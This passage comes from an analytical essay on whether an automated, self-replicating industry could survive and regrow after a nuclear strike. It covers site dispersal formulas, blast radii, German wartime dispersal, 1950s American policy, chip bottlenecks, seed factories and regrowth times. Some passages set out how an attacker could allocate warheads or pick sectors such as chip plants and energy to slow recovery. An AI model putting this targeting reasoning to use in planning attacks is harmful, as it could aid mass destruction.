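The formula gives a misleading answer for most real industries, because their plants differ greatly in size. Suppose the country has 10,000 sites, but the largest 1,000 hold 80% of its capacity. If a rival knows this and aims one warhead at each of the 1,000, 36% of capacity survives, compared with 92% if all 10,000 sites were equal. If the largest 500 sites hold the 80%, the rival does better to aim two warheads at each, and only 23% survives.

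As long as the rival uses one warhead per site, the general formula is s = 1 − p × (the share of capacity in the W largest sites). The total number of sites no longer appears in it. A government could add thousands of small workshops and barely change s, because the rival would not target them.

American steel in the 1950s was an extreme case of concentrated industry. *War against the Center* (2001), Peter Galison's history of how bombing shaped ideas about cities and networks, reports a warning by the steel executive Ben Moreell that ten hydrogen bombs could destroy 75% of the country's steelmaking capacity. Moreell's industry council proposed dispersing a quarter of steel capacity into many single-function plants. In 1955, a writer in a chemical trade journal calculated that four hydrogen bombs could destroy half the capacity for making instruments and related products.

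The rival also has to know where the sites are and which ones matter. If it can locate only 500 of 1,000 equal sites, 52% of the industry survives instead of 20%, even if it aims two warheads at each site it has located. Secrecy can therefore partly substitute for having more sites. After German aircraft makers dispersed during the Second World War, Allied intelligence on them deteriorated, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). The Allies estimated that Germany would build 22,440 aircraft in 1944, but German records show deliveries of 39,807. Satellites make such concealment harder today, especially for mines and solar farms, which are large and can't work under a forest canopy.

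### How far apart the sites must be

One warhead can destroy two factories on opposite sides of a road. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a one-megaton warhead that explodes 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) above the ground raises air pressure by at least 10 pounds per square inch (psi) out to 4.8 kilometres, enough to collapse most factories. At 7 kilometres the increase is 5 psi, which destroys lightly built commercial buildings and severely damages heavier ones.

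If 10 psi is enough to destroy a factory, a warhead aimed at one site will also destroy any other within 4.8 kilometres. The rival can also aim halfway between two sites, so they must be more than two damage radii apart, or 9.6 kilometres, to keep one warhead from destroying both. Flimsier equipment needs more room, such as the thin plastic solar film in Binder's fast-growing design, which would presumably tear well beyond the distance at which a factory collapses.

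These distances grow more slowly than a warhead's yield, the energy of its explosion. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a standard American handbook, states that the distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield. A warhead with eight times the yield therefore has twice the damage radius and covers four times the area. A 125-kiloton warhead has an eighth of the yield of a one-megaton warhead and half its damage radius, so it covers about 18 square kilometres instead of 72. Eight 125-kiloton warheads together have the same yield as the one-megaton warhead but cover twice the area.

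When factories are far apart, the number of warheads matters much more than their total yield, because any energy beyond what is needed to destroy a site only damages the surrounding countryside. A rival facing such an industry would have reason to replace a few large warheads with many small ones.

Spacing also limits how many sites a country can have. On a square grid with 9.6 kilometres between neighbours, each site takes up about 92 square kilometres. Ten thousand sites would fit in a little under a tenth of the United States, but 100,000 would need nearly all of it, including mountains and cities. Britain has room for about 2,600. Smaller warheads would permit closer spacing, but a government that plans for them risks the rival keeping some large ones. Large countries can therefore disperse industry far more effectively than small ones, even if both have the same robots.

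### The cost of a site and the cost of a warhead

The leading state can disperse its industry by dividing the same capacity into smaller pieces, without building more. Dispersal then costs only what each additional division requires, such as another road, another power connection or a second copy of a machine that two halves of a factory could have shared.

By the formula, the leading state must add p/(1 − s) sites for each additional warhead that arrives if it wants to keep the same surviving fraction, s. That is one site at a surviving fraction of 20% and ten at 92%. Staying at 92% is therefore cheaper than adding warheads only if splitting the industry across one more site costs less than a tenth as much as one more arriving warhead. The cost of an arriving warhead includes its share of the cost of the missile and of all the warheads that the leading state destroys or intercepts.

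The comparison changes if the rival cares about the value it destroys. Suppose the invented country's industry is worth $20 trillion and is divided equally among 10,000 sites, so that each is worth $2 billion. A warhead destroys $1.6 billion on average. If each warhead costs $100 million to build and deliver, the rival destroys $16 of industry for every dollar it spends. The leading state would have to divide its industry among 160,000 sites before the rival only broke even. These prices are invented, but for a wide range of prices, dispersal can protect most of an industry with far fewer sites than it would take to make an attack cost more than it destroys.

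Splitting factories also makes them less efficient. Many kinds of machine cost less per unit of output when they are large, and long production runs reduce the time spent setting up machines. A single plant can move parts across the floor, whereas dispersed plants need trucks, trains and stocks of spare parts. The loss varies between industries.

### German aircraft production

As a precaution, German planners before the war built new aircraft plants in open country and, with rare exceptions, limited each building to about 75,000 square feet, so a typical plant was a group of buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres. The aircraft maker Focke-Wulf began moving work east from Bremen after British raids in 1940 and 1941. In 1942 the Air Ministry finished a study on dispersing the whole industry, but the high command disliked such a defensive measure and industrialists thought it costly. The general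 order to disperse came only in February 1944, when American bombers with fighter escorts were reaching targets deep in Germany.

Karl-Otto Saur, the official in charge, planned to divide the production of 27 main aircraft plants among 729 small ones. By the end of the war he had reached about 300. Engine makers moved from about 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August 1944. Each part was to have several sources, so that no single raid could stop production.

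John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who directed the Survey's work on the overall effects of bombing, later recalled in Outlook India's *Corporate Power* that fighter output rose in early 1944 after major raids. He credited the relocation of plants and more determined management.

Dispersal only partly explains the increase, however. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, managers had planned it six to nine months earlier, and the industry had at least twice the plant and equipment it needed before the main bombing campaign. Most factories were working a single shift. In principle, Germany could have lost half of them and made as many aircraft by running the other half for two shifts. An industry that already runs its equipment around the clock, as in Binder's fastest estimates, would have no such spare capacity.

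The Survey estimates that Germany lost production of about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when it reported building 53,000. It attributes about half the loss to destroyed plants and the other half to dispersal and inefficient operation afterwards. By these figures, dispersal reduced output by roughly an eighth of what the industry could otherwise have produced. According to the Survey, Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft without dispersing. The estimate is rough, but a loss of this size looks bearable for a country whose enemy is steadily destroying its large factories.

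The individual problems caused by dispersal are easier to document than their total effect. The industrialist Karl Frydag estimated that dispersed production needed 20% more workers, including people to move materials, inspect parts and track down missing ones. The new plants had too few experienced managers, and design changes became almost impossible to coordinate. Each small plant also needed its own jigs, the frames that hold parts in position during assembly, and there were too few toolmakers to supply them. Moving Junkers's engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen delayed it by three months.

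The Survey judged that "dispersal defeated itself", and the worst problem was transport. Some manufacturers made sections of the same aircraft several hundred miles apart, then brought them together for final assembly. From late 1944, Allied attacks on railways, bridges and roads stopped the parts from arriving. Factories still produced airframes and engines, but deliveries of finished aircraft collapsed as transport failed and fuel ran short.

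Germany had increased its number of buildings much more than its number of independent sites, because the workshops still depended on a shared transport network.

Some firms tried to protect factories by hiding them or putting them underground. Messerschmitt built wooden factories under trees, with green roofs, and the Allies never discovered the exact location of any of them. Hiding a factory was faster and cheaper than building one underground, according to the company's comparison of a forest factory at Gauting with an underground plant at Kematen. The forest factory took two months to build and cost 700,000 Reichsmarks, while the underground plant cost over four million and was still unfinished after ten months. The underground plant cost eight times as much per square foot of planned productive space, and thirteen times as much per square foot of finished space. However, it lost no working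 time to air raids, whereas the forest factory lost about 50 hours a month.

Daimler-Benz's experience in a gypsum mine near Heidelberg is the most instructive for self-replicating industry. The mine survived a heavy raid with little internal damage, but the bombs cut its power cables, access road and railway and disabled its main water plant. The managers concluded that an underground plant was hopeless unless it had at least its own power, water, forge, foundry, assembly and underground transport. Germany had no time to build such a nearly independent site.

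Wartime bombing is an imperfect guide to nuclear war. The Allies sent hundreds of aircraft against a single plant and still left many of its machine tools repairable under the rubble. A nuclear warhead is far more likely to destroy its target completely, so p is much higher. Large plants are therefore worse places to keep capacity than they were in 1944, and the number of sites matters more, because a dispersed industry can no longer rely on machinery surviving at the sites that are hit.

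### America's attempt in the 1950s

Galison writes that staff of the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, walking through the ruins of Hiroshima, noticed that the major factories had escaped serious damage because they stood at the edge of the city. They began to ask what the bomb would have done to an American city, and in 1946 they recommended partial dispersal. The government did little about it until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and the Korean War began the next year.

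President Truman's *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion* (1951) made dispersal national policy. Because established industrial centres owed part of their efficiency to concentration, Truman wanted the policy to apply mainly to new and expanding industries rather than existing factories, "lest the remedy become worse than the ill". New plants could be built near their existing markets. The government would favour dispersed sites when it granted tax benefits, scarce building materials, emergency loans and defence contracts, and when it built its own facilities.

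Under the security standard, new plants were supposed to be 10 to 20 miles from any densely populated or highly industrialised area. To apply it, local planners plotted factories and residents on a map and moved a transparent four-mile circle over them. They marked a target zone wherever the circle covered 16,000 workers in defence-related industries or 200,000 residents. They then drew a line ten miles outside the zone, and new plants were supposed to go beyond it without forming a new cluster.

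The policy met resistance immediately. TIME's *National Affairs Spread Out* reports that a coalition from the industrial north-east and Great Lakes had defeated a dispersal amendment in Congress only a month before Truman's order. Those states saw dispersal as a scheme to send their future factories elsewhere. Senator Theodore Green of Rhode Island also objected on military grounds that compact industrial areas are easier to defend than scattered plants. His argument is partly valid for defence against bombers, and it would also apply to missile defences that can protect only a small area.

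The American Planning Association's *Impact of Large Industries on Small Communities* notes that the government chose Aiken, South Carolina, for a hydrogen bomb plant partly because it was far from industrial concentrations. By mid-1955, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for tax relief under the programme, and officials had approved 58 local surveys by early 1956. The $30 billion covers all approved projects, including any that would have gone to the same places anyway.

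By 1960 little was left of the American dispersal programme. Ptak (2015), a bookseller who writes about old documents, quotes a congressional hearing from March of that year which found "no active program of dispersion". Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defence, said that he was still urging dispersal and pointed to new industry in Iowa. Congressman Chet Holifield replied that this was growth, not dispersal, since none of the industrial centres had shrunk. His test was harsh, because Truman's policy was meant to steer new plants away from targets and had never tried to shrink the existing centres. But the policy could hardly be called a success if the targets kept growing.

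The policy seems to have faded for several reasons. The government offered inducements but rarely compelled anyone, so firms moved when it suited them. Moreell's council estimated that dispersing the steel industry alone would cost $10 billion. Civil defence had little money under Truman, which, according to History News Network, is partly why its planners promoted dispersion.

Larger weapons also made the standard inadequate. By the cube-root rule, a 15-megaton bomb, the size of the largest American test in 1954, produces 5 psi almost 11 miles away. A plant that had moved ten miles out to escape an atomic bomb could still suffer severe damage if a hydrogen bomb fell near the edge of the city.

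Historians disagree about how much the dispersal policy changed. Most attribute the growth of the suburbs to prosperity and the wish to leave the inner city. *The Reduction of Urban Vulnerability* (2010) argues that these historians have neglected policymakers' fear of atomic attack. Galison accepts that housing shortages, property prices, racial tension and transport helped cause the move outwards, but thinks defence planning gave it money and a patriotic justification. Both accounts could be right about the suburbs, but that would not show that industry became much harder to destroy.

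### What human workers had to do with it

Planners in the 1940s and 1950s had to consider workers when moving factories. An early American typescript on defence against the atomic bomb, *Dispersal of Population, Government and Industries*, assumed that industry needed all 66 million people who lived in towns of 10,000 or more, so full dispersal meant resettling about half the population. The advocates Dudley describes in *Defensive dispersal and the nuclear imperative in postwar planning* wanted to move people and factories together into small satellite towns, which would have needed schools, shops, sewers and roads. Truman preferred sites near existing cities, which kept factories within reach of their workers but also close to the targets.

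Labour caused much of the trouble in Germany too. A typical forest factory had 21 buildings, seven of them barracks. In one salt mine, the lift to the 1,600-foot level was so small that shifts of workers had to be continually on the move. Damp and draughts in the Heidelberg mine made many people ill.

Full automation would remove most of these costs, since robots don't need housing or schools. It should also relieve the shortage of managers, because a developer can copy the AI system that runs one plant to a thousand others, provided each has enough computing power. A design change could reach every site on the same day. Extra robots would replace the 20% of extra workers in Germany, and in Binder's model robots are a small part of the cost of an automated economy.

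Rapid growth would also make dispersal easier. Truman's planners exempted existing industry because moving it was expensive, but in an economy that takes decades to double, that exempts most industry. After three doublings, seven-eighths of capacity is new. If capacity doubled every one to two years, a government could disperse most of its industry in three to six years by regulating only where new plants are built.

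Some obstacles to dispersal would remain even without human workers. A robot-run steelworks still has to receive ore and send out steel, and it may still be much cheaper to build one large works than ten small ones. Replacing workers with robots would not shorten supply lines like those that failed in Germany. Regions would still compete for the factories, perhaps more fiercely if the factories brought tax revenue without needing residents. A leading state trying to outgrow its rivals quickly might also be unwilling to give up even an eighth of its output for protection against a war it hopes to avoid. Private owners would have even less reason to pay for that protection, since most of the benefit of making the country harder to destroy goes to others.

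## What dispersed factories would still depend on in common

A country could scatter 10,000 factories across its territory and still get all its chips from five plants. If the factories were independent, 1,000 warheads would leave 92% of them standing, by the calculation for equal sites. But a rival could aim three warheads at each chip plant, 15 in all, and have a 96% chance of destroying all five. The factories could then keep working with their existing robots, but they couldn't build more.

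The industry would then run down slowly. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, an engineering assessment of settlements in space, describes this with a simple equation. If K is the stock of working equipment, P the new equipment added each year and δ the share that wears out each year, then

dK/dt = P − δK

If nothing new arrives and a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, half of it is gone in about seven years. A small supply of new equipment can sustain an industry, but only up to a size equal to the amount added each year divided by the fraction that wears out each year. In one of Turyshev's examples, a settlement that adds 3,000 tonnes of equipment a year reaches its planned size in about 13 years. If it adds only 1,000 tonnes a year, it never reaches that size, because wear offsets the additions before then.

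### Closure and the smallest seed

Closure is the share of its own needs that a replicating system can meet. A high but incomplete figure is misleading, because a plant that makes 95% of its parts grows at full speed until it runs out of the other 5%, and then it stops. Turyshev lists electronics, seals and catalysts among the small items that could stop a nearly complete factory.

According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, full closure requires a factory to make all of its components and all the tools that make them. Those tools have parts too, which may require more tools. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires half a new kind on average. The list of parts then grows by 500, then 250, and levels off at 2,000. If each kind requires 0.9 new kinds, the list levels off at 10,000, and if each requires one or more, it grows without limit.

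The world economy shows that the list ends, since people have made all its machines with other machines. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines can be. Engineers call the smallest such set a seed. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) defines "seed mass" as the minimum mass of a factory that can produce everything it needs for growth. For a country that fears a nuclear strike, the size of the seed determines how much industry has to survive in one connected piece.

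### NASA's lunar factory

A 1980 NASA summer study, which Freitas helped to write up, made the most detailed early attempt to design a seed. Its report, *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), describes a circular factory on the Moon, 120 metres across, with a roof of solar cells. Robots would dig up lunar soil, chemical plants would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would make these into parts and assemble them.

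As trial values, the team assumed that the seed would weigh 100 tonnes and build its own weight in new equipment each year. It chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could carry roughly that much, and partly because some equipment works badly below a certain size. The smallest practical version of one chemical plant, for example, weighed about a tonne. The team's estimates for the separate parts of the factory added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, which is consistent with the trial value but hardly confirms it. Estimates of the power supply ranged from 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts.

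NASA's report also gives a closure of 90–96%, but this comes from earlier studies of space factories that would make other products, not copies of themselves. The team called the missing 4–10% "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These parts weigh little, so a lunar factory could import them cheaply at first.

The team's own calculations of closure covered raw materials. A factory built from 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product, while one that used the 84 elements found in American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms. But both could get more than 90% of their materials from 14 kilograms or less, so nearly all the extra soil is needed for the last tenth. A designer who wants full closure therefore has a strong reason to use only a few common materials.

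Chipmaking was the weakest part of the design. The team allowed about three tonnes for electronics production. One large American chip plant begun in 2011 called for 45,000 tons of steel in its structure and foundations, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on the vulnerability of the chip industry. A lunar factory would need far fewer chips, and simpler ones, but the comparison suggests that the three-tonne figure was a placeholder.

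The masses in such studies are a poor guide to the size of a seed on Earth, where nobody has to launch it and the materials are better. A large country could afford a seed of many millions of tonnes. The list of hard-to-make parts is more useful, because chips and precision instruments are difficult to make anywhere.

### Later designs still import their chips

Later engineers have proposed lighter seeds, partly by giving up full closure at the start. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) calculated that a lunar industry could become self-sustaining in about 20 years with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment landed from Earth over that period. The first machines would be too simple to copy themselves, but they would build crude successors, which would build better ones over several generations. The industry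 would import its chips until the fifth generation.

Metzger and colleagues argue for putting off chipmaking because the equipment is heavy and would take up much of the young industry's resources. But they found that the industry can't rely on imported chips for long, because an industry that grows exponentially soon needs more chips than anyone can afford to launch.

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimate that a small spacecraft using near-term technology could make 70% of a copy of itself, by mass. The spacecraft would carry its microchips from Earth. The factory in *Guided Self Replicating Factory* would also get its most complicated machinery from Earth, and people would operate it.

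Turyshev's October 2026 assessment is no more encouraging about full closure. He expects early settlements to import valves, seals, precision bearings and sensors, and notes that nobody has shown how to build a complete power plant from local materials. In his example of a small production line, local manufacturing cuts ten years of deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419 tonnes, but the line still depends on imported inputs. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) is more optimistic and treats large self-replicating probes as a technology within humanity's near-term reach, though nobody has yet built one.

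### Inputs that many sites share

Advanced chips are the clearest example of a shared input on Earth. By the mid-2020s, one company made most of the world's most advanced processors, and another was the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest circuit patterns. *Slowing Moore's Law* attributes this concentration to cost. A chip plant cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by 2017 the head of one chipmaker expected the next generations to cost $10 billion to $18 billion. Few companies sell enough chips to recover that much. The essay adds that the industry developed during unusually peaceful decades, so its steady progress is poor evidence that it could withstand an attack.

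The computing that runs the robots is also concentrated. AI companies now build data centres that use about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At the 12 kilowatts per server that Binder assumes in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, such a site holds more than 80,000 servers. By his central estimate, which is very uncertain, those servers could do the mental work of more than eight million people. A robot with an onboard computer might keep walking and lifting if it lost contact with the data centre, but it might have no system to plan its work.

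A shared electricity grid links sites that have nothing else in common. A factory with its own solar panels and batteries can do without the grid, but it then needs its own storage, which a grid would let it share. A partial loss of power also reduces growth first. Turyshev gives the example of a settlement with four 10-megawatt generators and a peak demand of 22.9 megawatts. If it loses two generators, it can still run essential services, but only by shutting down manufacturing, so worn-out equipment isn't replaced. Even this requires each generator to have its own cooling, controls and fuel supply.

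The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can damage electronics and power lines across a large part of a continent, so spreading factories out gives little protection against it. Shielding and spare equipment can reduce the damage, but it is hard to predict how much of a robotic industry would keep working.

Dispersed factories would also depend, less visibly, on transport and specialised materials. Germany's scattered aircraft workshops failed when the railways failed, and robot factories that exchange parts would have the same weakness. A steelworks with plenty of ore may still run out of the heat-resistant lining for its furnaces. A chip plant needs very pure water and chemicals, often from one of only a few suppliers.

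### Large plants grow faster, and small ones survive better

A government could try to make every site self-sufficient, but Metzger and colleagues argue against doing so even on the Moon, because businesses don't copy themselves whole and animals can reproduce only with the support of many other species. They expect specialised sites to trade with each other, and suggest that a single laboratory could house all the Moon's chipmaking machines. Sharing one laboratory would be efficient, but the whole industry would then depend on that building for its chips.

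Binder's doubling times of about a year are also for a complete economy. His model leaves out foreign trade, so it assumes the country can make everything it needs. The result doesn't imply that a single site could double in a year, or that a country could do so after a war cut off its chip imports.

A rule of thumb from chemical engineering gives a rough estimate of the cost of self-sufficiency. A plant's cost tends to rise with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so a plant with ten times the capacity costs about four times as much. Ten small plants therefore cost about 2.5 times as much as one large plant with the same total capacity. The table applies this rule to a whole industry that would double in a year if it were a single connected set. It assumes that each smaller set has one chip plant, that the rival spreads 1,000 warheads over those plants, and that each warhead has an 80% chance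 of destroying its target.

| Self-sufficient sets | Total cost of equipment | Doubling time | Sets that keep their chip plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | almost certainly none |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 years | almost certainly none |
| 100 | 6.3 | 6.3 years | almost certainly none |
| 1,000 | 16 | 16 years | about 200 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 40 years | about 9,200 |

These figures probably exaggerate the tradeoff. A large country already has many steelworks and machine shops, so it could divide them among several regions without making any of them smaller. The rival also may not know where every chip plant is. But the table does show a conflict between two premises of the regrowth argument. Premise 2 needs many independent sites and premise 3 needs fast doubling, and making sites more independent tends to slow doubling.

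### The attack on German ball bearings

Planners have overestimated bottlenecks before. In 1943, American air commanders thought ball bearings were a bottleneck for German industry. Almost every engine, vehicle and machine tool needed them, and plants around a single town made about half of Germany's supply.

According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report on the war in Europe, production there dropped to 35% of its earlier level after the first big raid, in August. A second raid in October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers and didn't return for four months. In that time, the Germans put one official in charge, with first call on workers and materials, and spread production over more places. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing, and manufacturers drew on large stocks. By the autumn of 1944, production had recovered. The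 Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

This is good evidence that an industry can have more slack than its enemies think. Outsiders could see where the bearings came from, but not how many were in storage or how many machines could do without them. An analyst of today's chip industry could underestimate its slack in the same way.

However, the Germans also had luck that a country might not have in a nuclear war. Many of their machine tools survived the bombs, as in the aircraft plants, but few would survive a nuclear warhead. The recovery also depended on the four-month pause, which gave the Germans time to make changes. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later claimed with hindsight that sustained attacks on the bearing plants would have brought arms production to a standstill within months. Chips would also be harder to replace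 than bearings, because no simpler component can do the job of a processor, whereas a plain bearing can often replace a ball bearing.

### Stockpiles, simpler chips and spare plants

The easiest remedy is to store the parts that are hardest to make. Chips are small and light, so a government could keep them in many places. But a growing industry uses up a stockpile surprisingly fast. If it needs D chips a year at the start and grows at rate g, a stock of S chips lasts

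t = ln(1 + gS/D) / g

At constant demand, a stock of chips ten times the annual requirement would last ten years. If the industry doubles every year, the same stock lasts about three. Regrowth also needs a very large stock, because an industry that has lost half its robots needs a set of chips for each one it replaces, as well as spares for those still working. Once the stock is gone, growth stops unless a chip plant has reopened.

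A stock of spare machines lasts longer if robots can repair the broken ones. In an example from Turyshev, a site has 20 machines that each fail about once in 30 years. The site needs eight spares for a 99% chance of not running out during five years without deliveries. If it can repair a failed machine in about five weeks, one spare is enough. The calculation assumes that the machines fail independently, which is reasonable for wear but not for a nuclear attack.

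Simpler chips would reduce dependence on a few advanced plants. According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, 20 manufacturers could make an old generation of chips in 2012, but only five could make the newest. Older designs use more electricity and material for the same computing. The extra cost might be affordable, since the economy in Binder's model still doubles in 18 months when robots and computing both cost ten times as much. But older plants also need lithography machines and pure chemicals. Engineers would have to adapt the AI systems to the slower chips before the war, because afterwards they might not have the computers to do it.

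A government could also duplicate only the scarcest plants. Electronics makes up 6.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. If it has a similar share of the equipment, then by the same rule of thumb, dividing electronics alone among 1,000 sites would roughly double the total cost of equipment, and the industry would double in size every two years rather than every 16, as in the table. But the 1,000 chip plants may still buy their lithography machines from one factory. If the government duplicates that factory too, the industry will still be vulnerable at the next supplier its plants share.

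Identical plants can also fail together. If two machines each break down once a decade, take a week to repair and fail independently, both will be out of action at once only about once in 2,600 years. Turyshev warns that this calculation doesn't hold when identical machines share a contaminated supply or a software defect. If copies of a single AI system run every plant, one flaw in it could stop them all.

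Software and designs are much easier to protect than machines. NASA's team estimated that a complete description of its lunar factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Today's AI systems and factory designs take up much more space, but a government could still keep copies in hundreds of bunkers. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes* recommends error-correcting codes for machines that copy themselves over many generations. These codes can also stop the stored copies from degrading, but they can't correct a mistake in the original.

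A stored design is useful only to someone with the machines to carry it out. Modern chip plants need computers to run them, and those computers need chips. Precision work also requires physical reference standards for calibrating instruments, and Turyshev counts these standards as outside support if a settlement can't replace them. If enough older computers and machine tools survived, robots could use them to build better ones, much as Metzger and colleagues propose for the Moon. In that proposal, the process takes about 20 years, even with full technical knowledge and imported chips for the early generations.

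## How long regrowth would take after a strike

If enough of an automated industry survives a nuclear strike to make everything it needs, including its own chips, the time it takes to return to its former size depends, in the simplest case, on the surviving fraction (s) and the doubling time (T).

Capacity starts at s and doubles every T, so after a time t it has grown to s × 2^(t/T). The industry has regrown when this reaches 1, its level before the strike. Solving for t gives

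regrowth time = T × log2(1/s)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to regain full capacity. An industry with an eighth of its capacity left needs three doublings, first to a quarter, then to a half, then to the whole.

### The surviving share and the speed of growth

The table uses three doubling times. Two come from Binder's calculations for equipment that runs around the clock: 1.2 years if the economy reinvests everything and 2.2 years if people consume part of the output. The third, one month, would require production methods far better than today's.

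| Doubling time | 50% survives | 10% survives | 1% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 3.3 months | 6.6 months |
| 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
| 2.2 years | 2.2 years | 7.3 years | 14.6 years |

Regrowth takes twice as long if the surviving share falls from 10% to 1%, but 26 times as long if the doubling time rises from one month to 2.2 years. Most of the uncertainty about regrowth therefore comes from the doubling time, T.

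Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a peacetime example of how little the starting size matters. Investors divert part of an ordinary economy's output into a new, fully automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13% of output each year, and in about twelve if they divert only 0.1%.

Doubling the surviving share s saves one doubling time T, which is a larger fraction of the regrowth time when s is large. It saves one doubling out of 6.6 when s is 1%, and one out of two when s is 25%. Halving T always halves the regrowth time, so a country gains more by halving T than by doubling s if s is below 25%, and less if s is above 25%.

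The next table applies the formula to the invented country with equal, independent sites. The country faces 1,000 warheads, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target, and T is 1.2 years.

| Sites | Surviving fraction | Regrowth time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 5.6 years |
| 1,000 | 20% | 2.8 years |
| 2,000 | 60% | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 92% | under 2 months |
| 100,000 | 99.2% | 5 days |

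Doubling the number of sites shortens regrowth at least as much as halving T would, because the rival has to spread its warheads more thinly. Going from 500 sites to 1,000 raises the surviving fraction fivefold.

If the industry is spread over 10,000 sites, fast replication hardly matters, because an ordinary economy growing at 3% a year would make up a loss of 8% in under three years. Self-replication makes the most difference when a strike destroys nearly everything but leaves enough working equipment to start replicating again. If no site survives, the industry cannot regrow by replication, however short its doubling time. With 100 sites and ten warheads for each, the chance that even one site survives is about one in 100,000.

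If the sites have to be self-sufficient, T is much longer than 1.2 years. By the rule of thumb from chemical engineering, a country with 1,000 self-sufficient sets of factories doubles its industry every 16 years and would need 37 years to regrow from 20% of its former size. A country with 10,000 sets doubles its industry every 40 years, but it would regain its former size in about five years because it loses so little. The second country is much better prepared for nuclear war, but it grows so slowly in peacetime that it would be unlikely to become the leading state.

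### When the damage is uneven

Real damage would hit some industries harder than others, and the scarcest one would limit output. A country left with all its steelworks but only a tenth of its machine shops couldn't keep building nine-tenths of its usual machines by using more steel.

In the toy economy described earlier, a steel mill and a machine shop have 50 machines each, and the mill makes just enough steel for the shop to build 100 new machines a year. If a strike destroyed 45 machines in the shop and none in the mill, 55 would survive. If the survivors could move freely between mill and shop, the economy would have 100 machines again in about seven months.

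If the mill's machines can't move, the five left in the shop build only ten machines a year at first, and most of the mill stands idle. Even if every new machine goes into the shop, the shop needs about 14 months to get back to 50 machines. An attacker can therefore double the regrowth time by concentrating the same damage on one industry.

Fourteen months is only half the 28 months regrowth would take if 10% of both industries survived. The intact mill can supply all the steel the shop needs, so the shop can keep every machine it builds until it has recovered. Uneven damage delays regrowth more than the average survival rate would suggest, but less than the survival rate of the scarcest industry would.

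German synthetic rubber shows how a shortage spreads from one industry to another. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), American bombers hit the plant at Hüls in June 1943 and closed it for a month. The plant took three months to get back to 72% of capacity and seven to recover fully. Its output dropped again in the summer of 1944 because bombers had knocked out the oil plants in the Ruhr that supplied its gas. The largest rubber plant, at Schkopau, stopped when it lost its hydrogen supply from the oil plant at Leuna. By the end of that year, Germany was making about a sixth as much rubber as at its wartime peak.

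However, the Survey found no sign that the rubber shortage had limited war production or the army's movements before Germany surrendered. The loss of an input may take months to affect a country, and an industry that regrows within that time might not be affected at all.

### Growing with the wrong mix of industries

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is the closest model of an economy that has to grow out of a poor mix of industries. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services, but too little machinery and metal for rapid growth. Binder assumes that robots and AI systems suddenly become able to do all the work, and calculates how quickly a planner could correct this imbalance. He divides the economy into 71 sectors, limits each one's output to what its equipment can produce, and keeps consumption at its present level.

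Machinery and metals double within months, because they start small compared with what fast growth requires. Energy grows the slowest of the essential sectors, because it is already large and new power plants need a lot of equipment. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs it.

At best, with equipment running around the clock and no construction delays, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. The second doubling takes another 1.4 years and the third 1.1. With the right mix from the start, this version of the economy would double about once a year, so three doublings would take about three years instead of 4.9. By these figures, the wrong mix adds about two years, nearly all of it during the first two doublings.

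More realistic assumptions lengthen these times. An average construction delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years raises the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. If the economy also saves half its output and new capital takes half a year to arrive, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3 years. Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Even with a saving rate of 30% and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes less than seven years.

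According to the turnpike theorem in economics, a planner with a distant goal should first shift the economy towards the mix that grows fastest, let it grow, and switch near the end to the goods he wants. The theorem is named after the American word for a toll motorway, because a driver with a long way to go should usually detour to the motorway and stay on it until near the destination.

A country recovering from a strike should therefore rebuild machine shops, metalworks and construction first, even if its government ultimately wants missiles or houses. This order is worthwhile only when much of the country's industry must be rebuilt. A country that has lost 8% of its industry would probably do better to replace the missing plants directly.

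An industry that was growing at top speed before the war would have the right mix of sectors. If a strike destroyed the same share of every sector, the mix would still be right, and the simple formula would estimate regrowth time fairly well. A rival that wanted to slow regrowth would therefore do better to destroy a larger share of some sectors than of others. Binder's results suggest that energy would be a good target, because it takes so long to rebuild.

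But Binder models a peacetime transition, not recovery from an attack. He assumes that every sector starts out working and that foreign trade continues at its present level. His 2.4 years is the time an intact economy needs to double its energy output, so it isn't an estimate of how long a country would take to recover from losing half its power plants. Recovery could take longer, because the country might have completely lost some essential product, such as chips, that the model lumps into a larger sector. It could also be faster, because a leading state would already have the robot factories that today's economy has to build from almost nothing.

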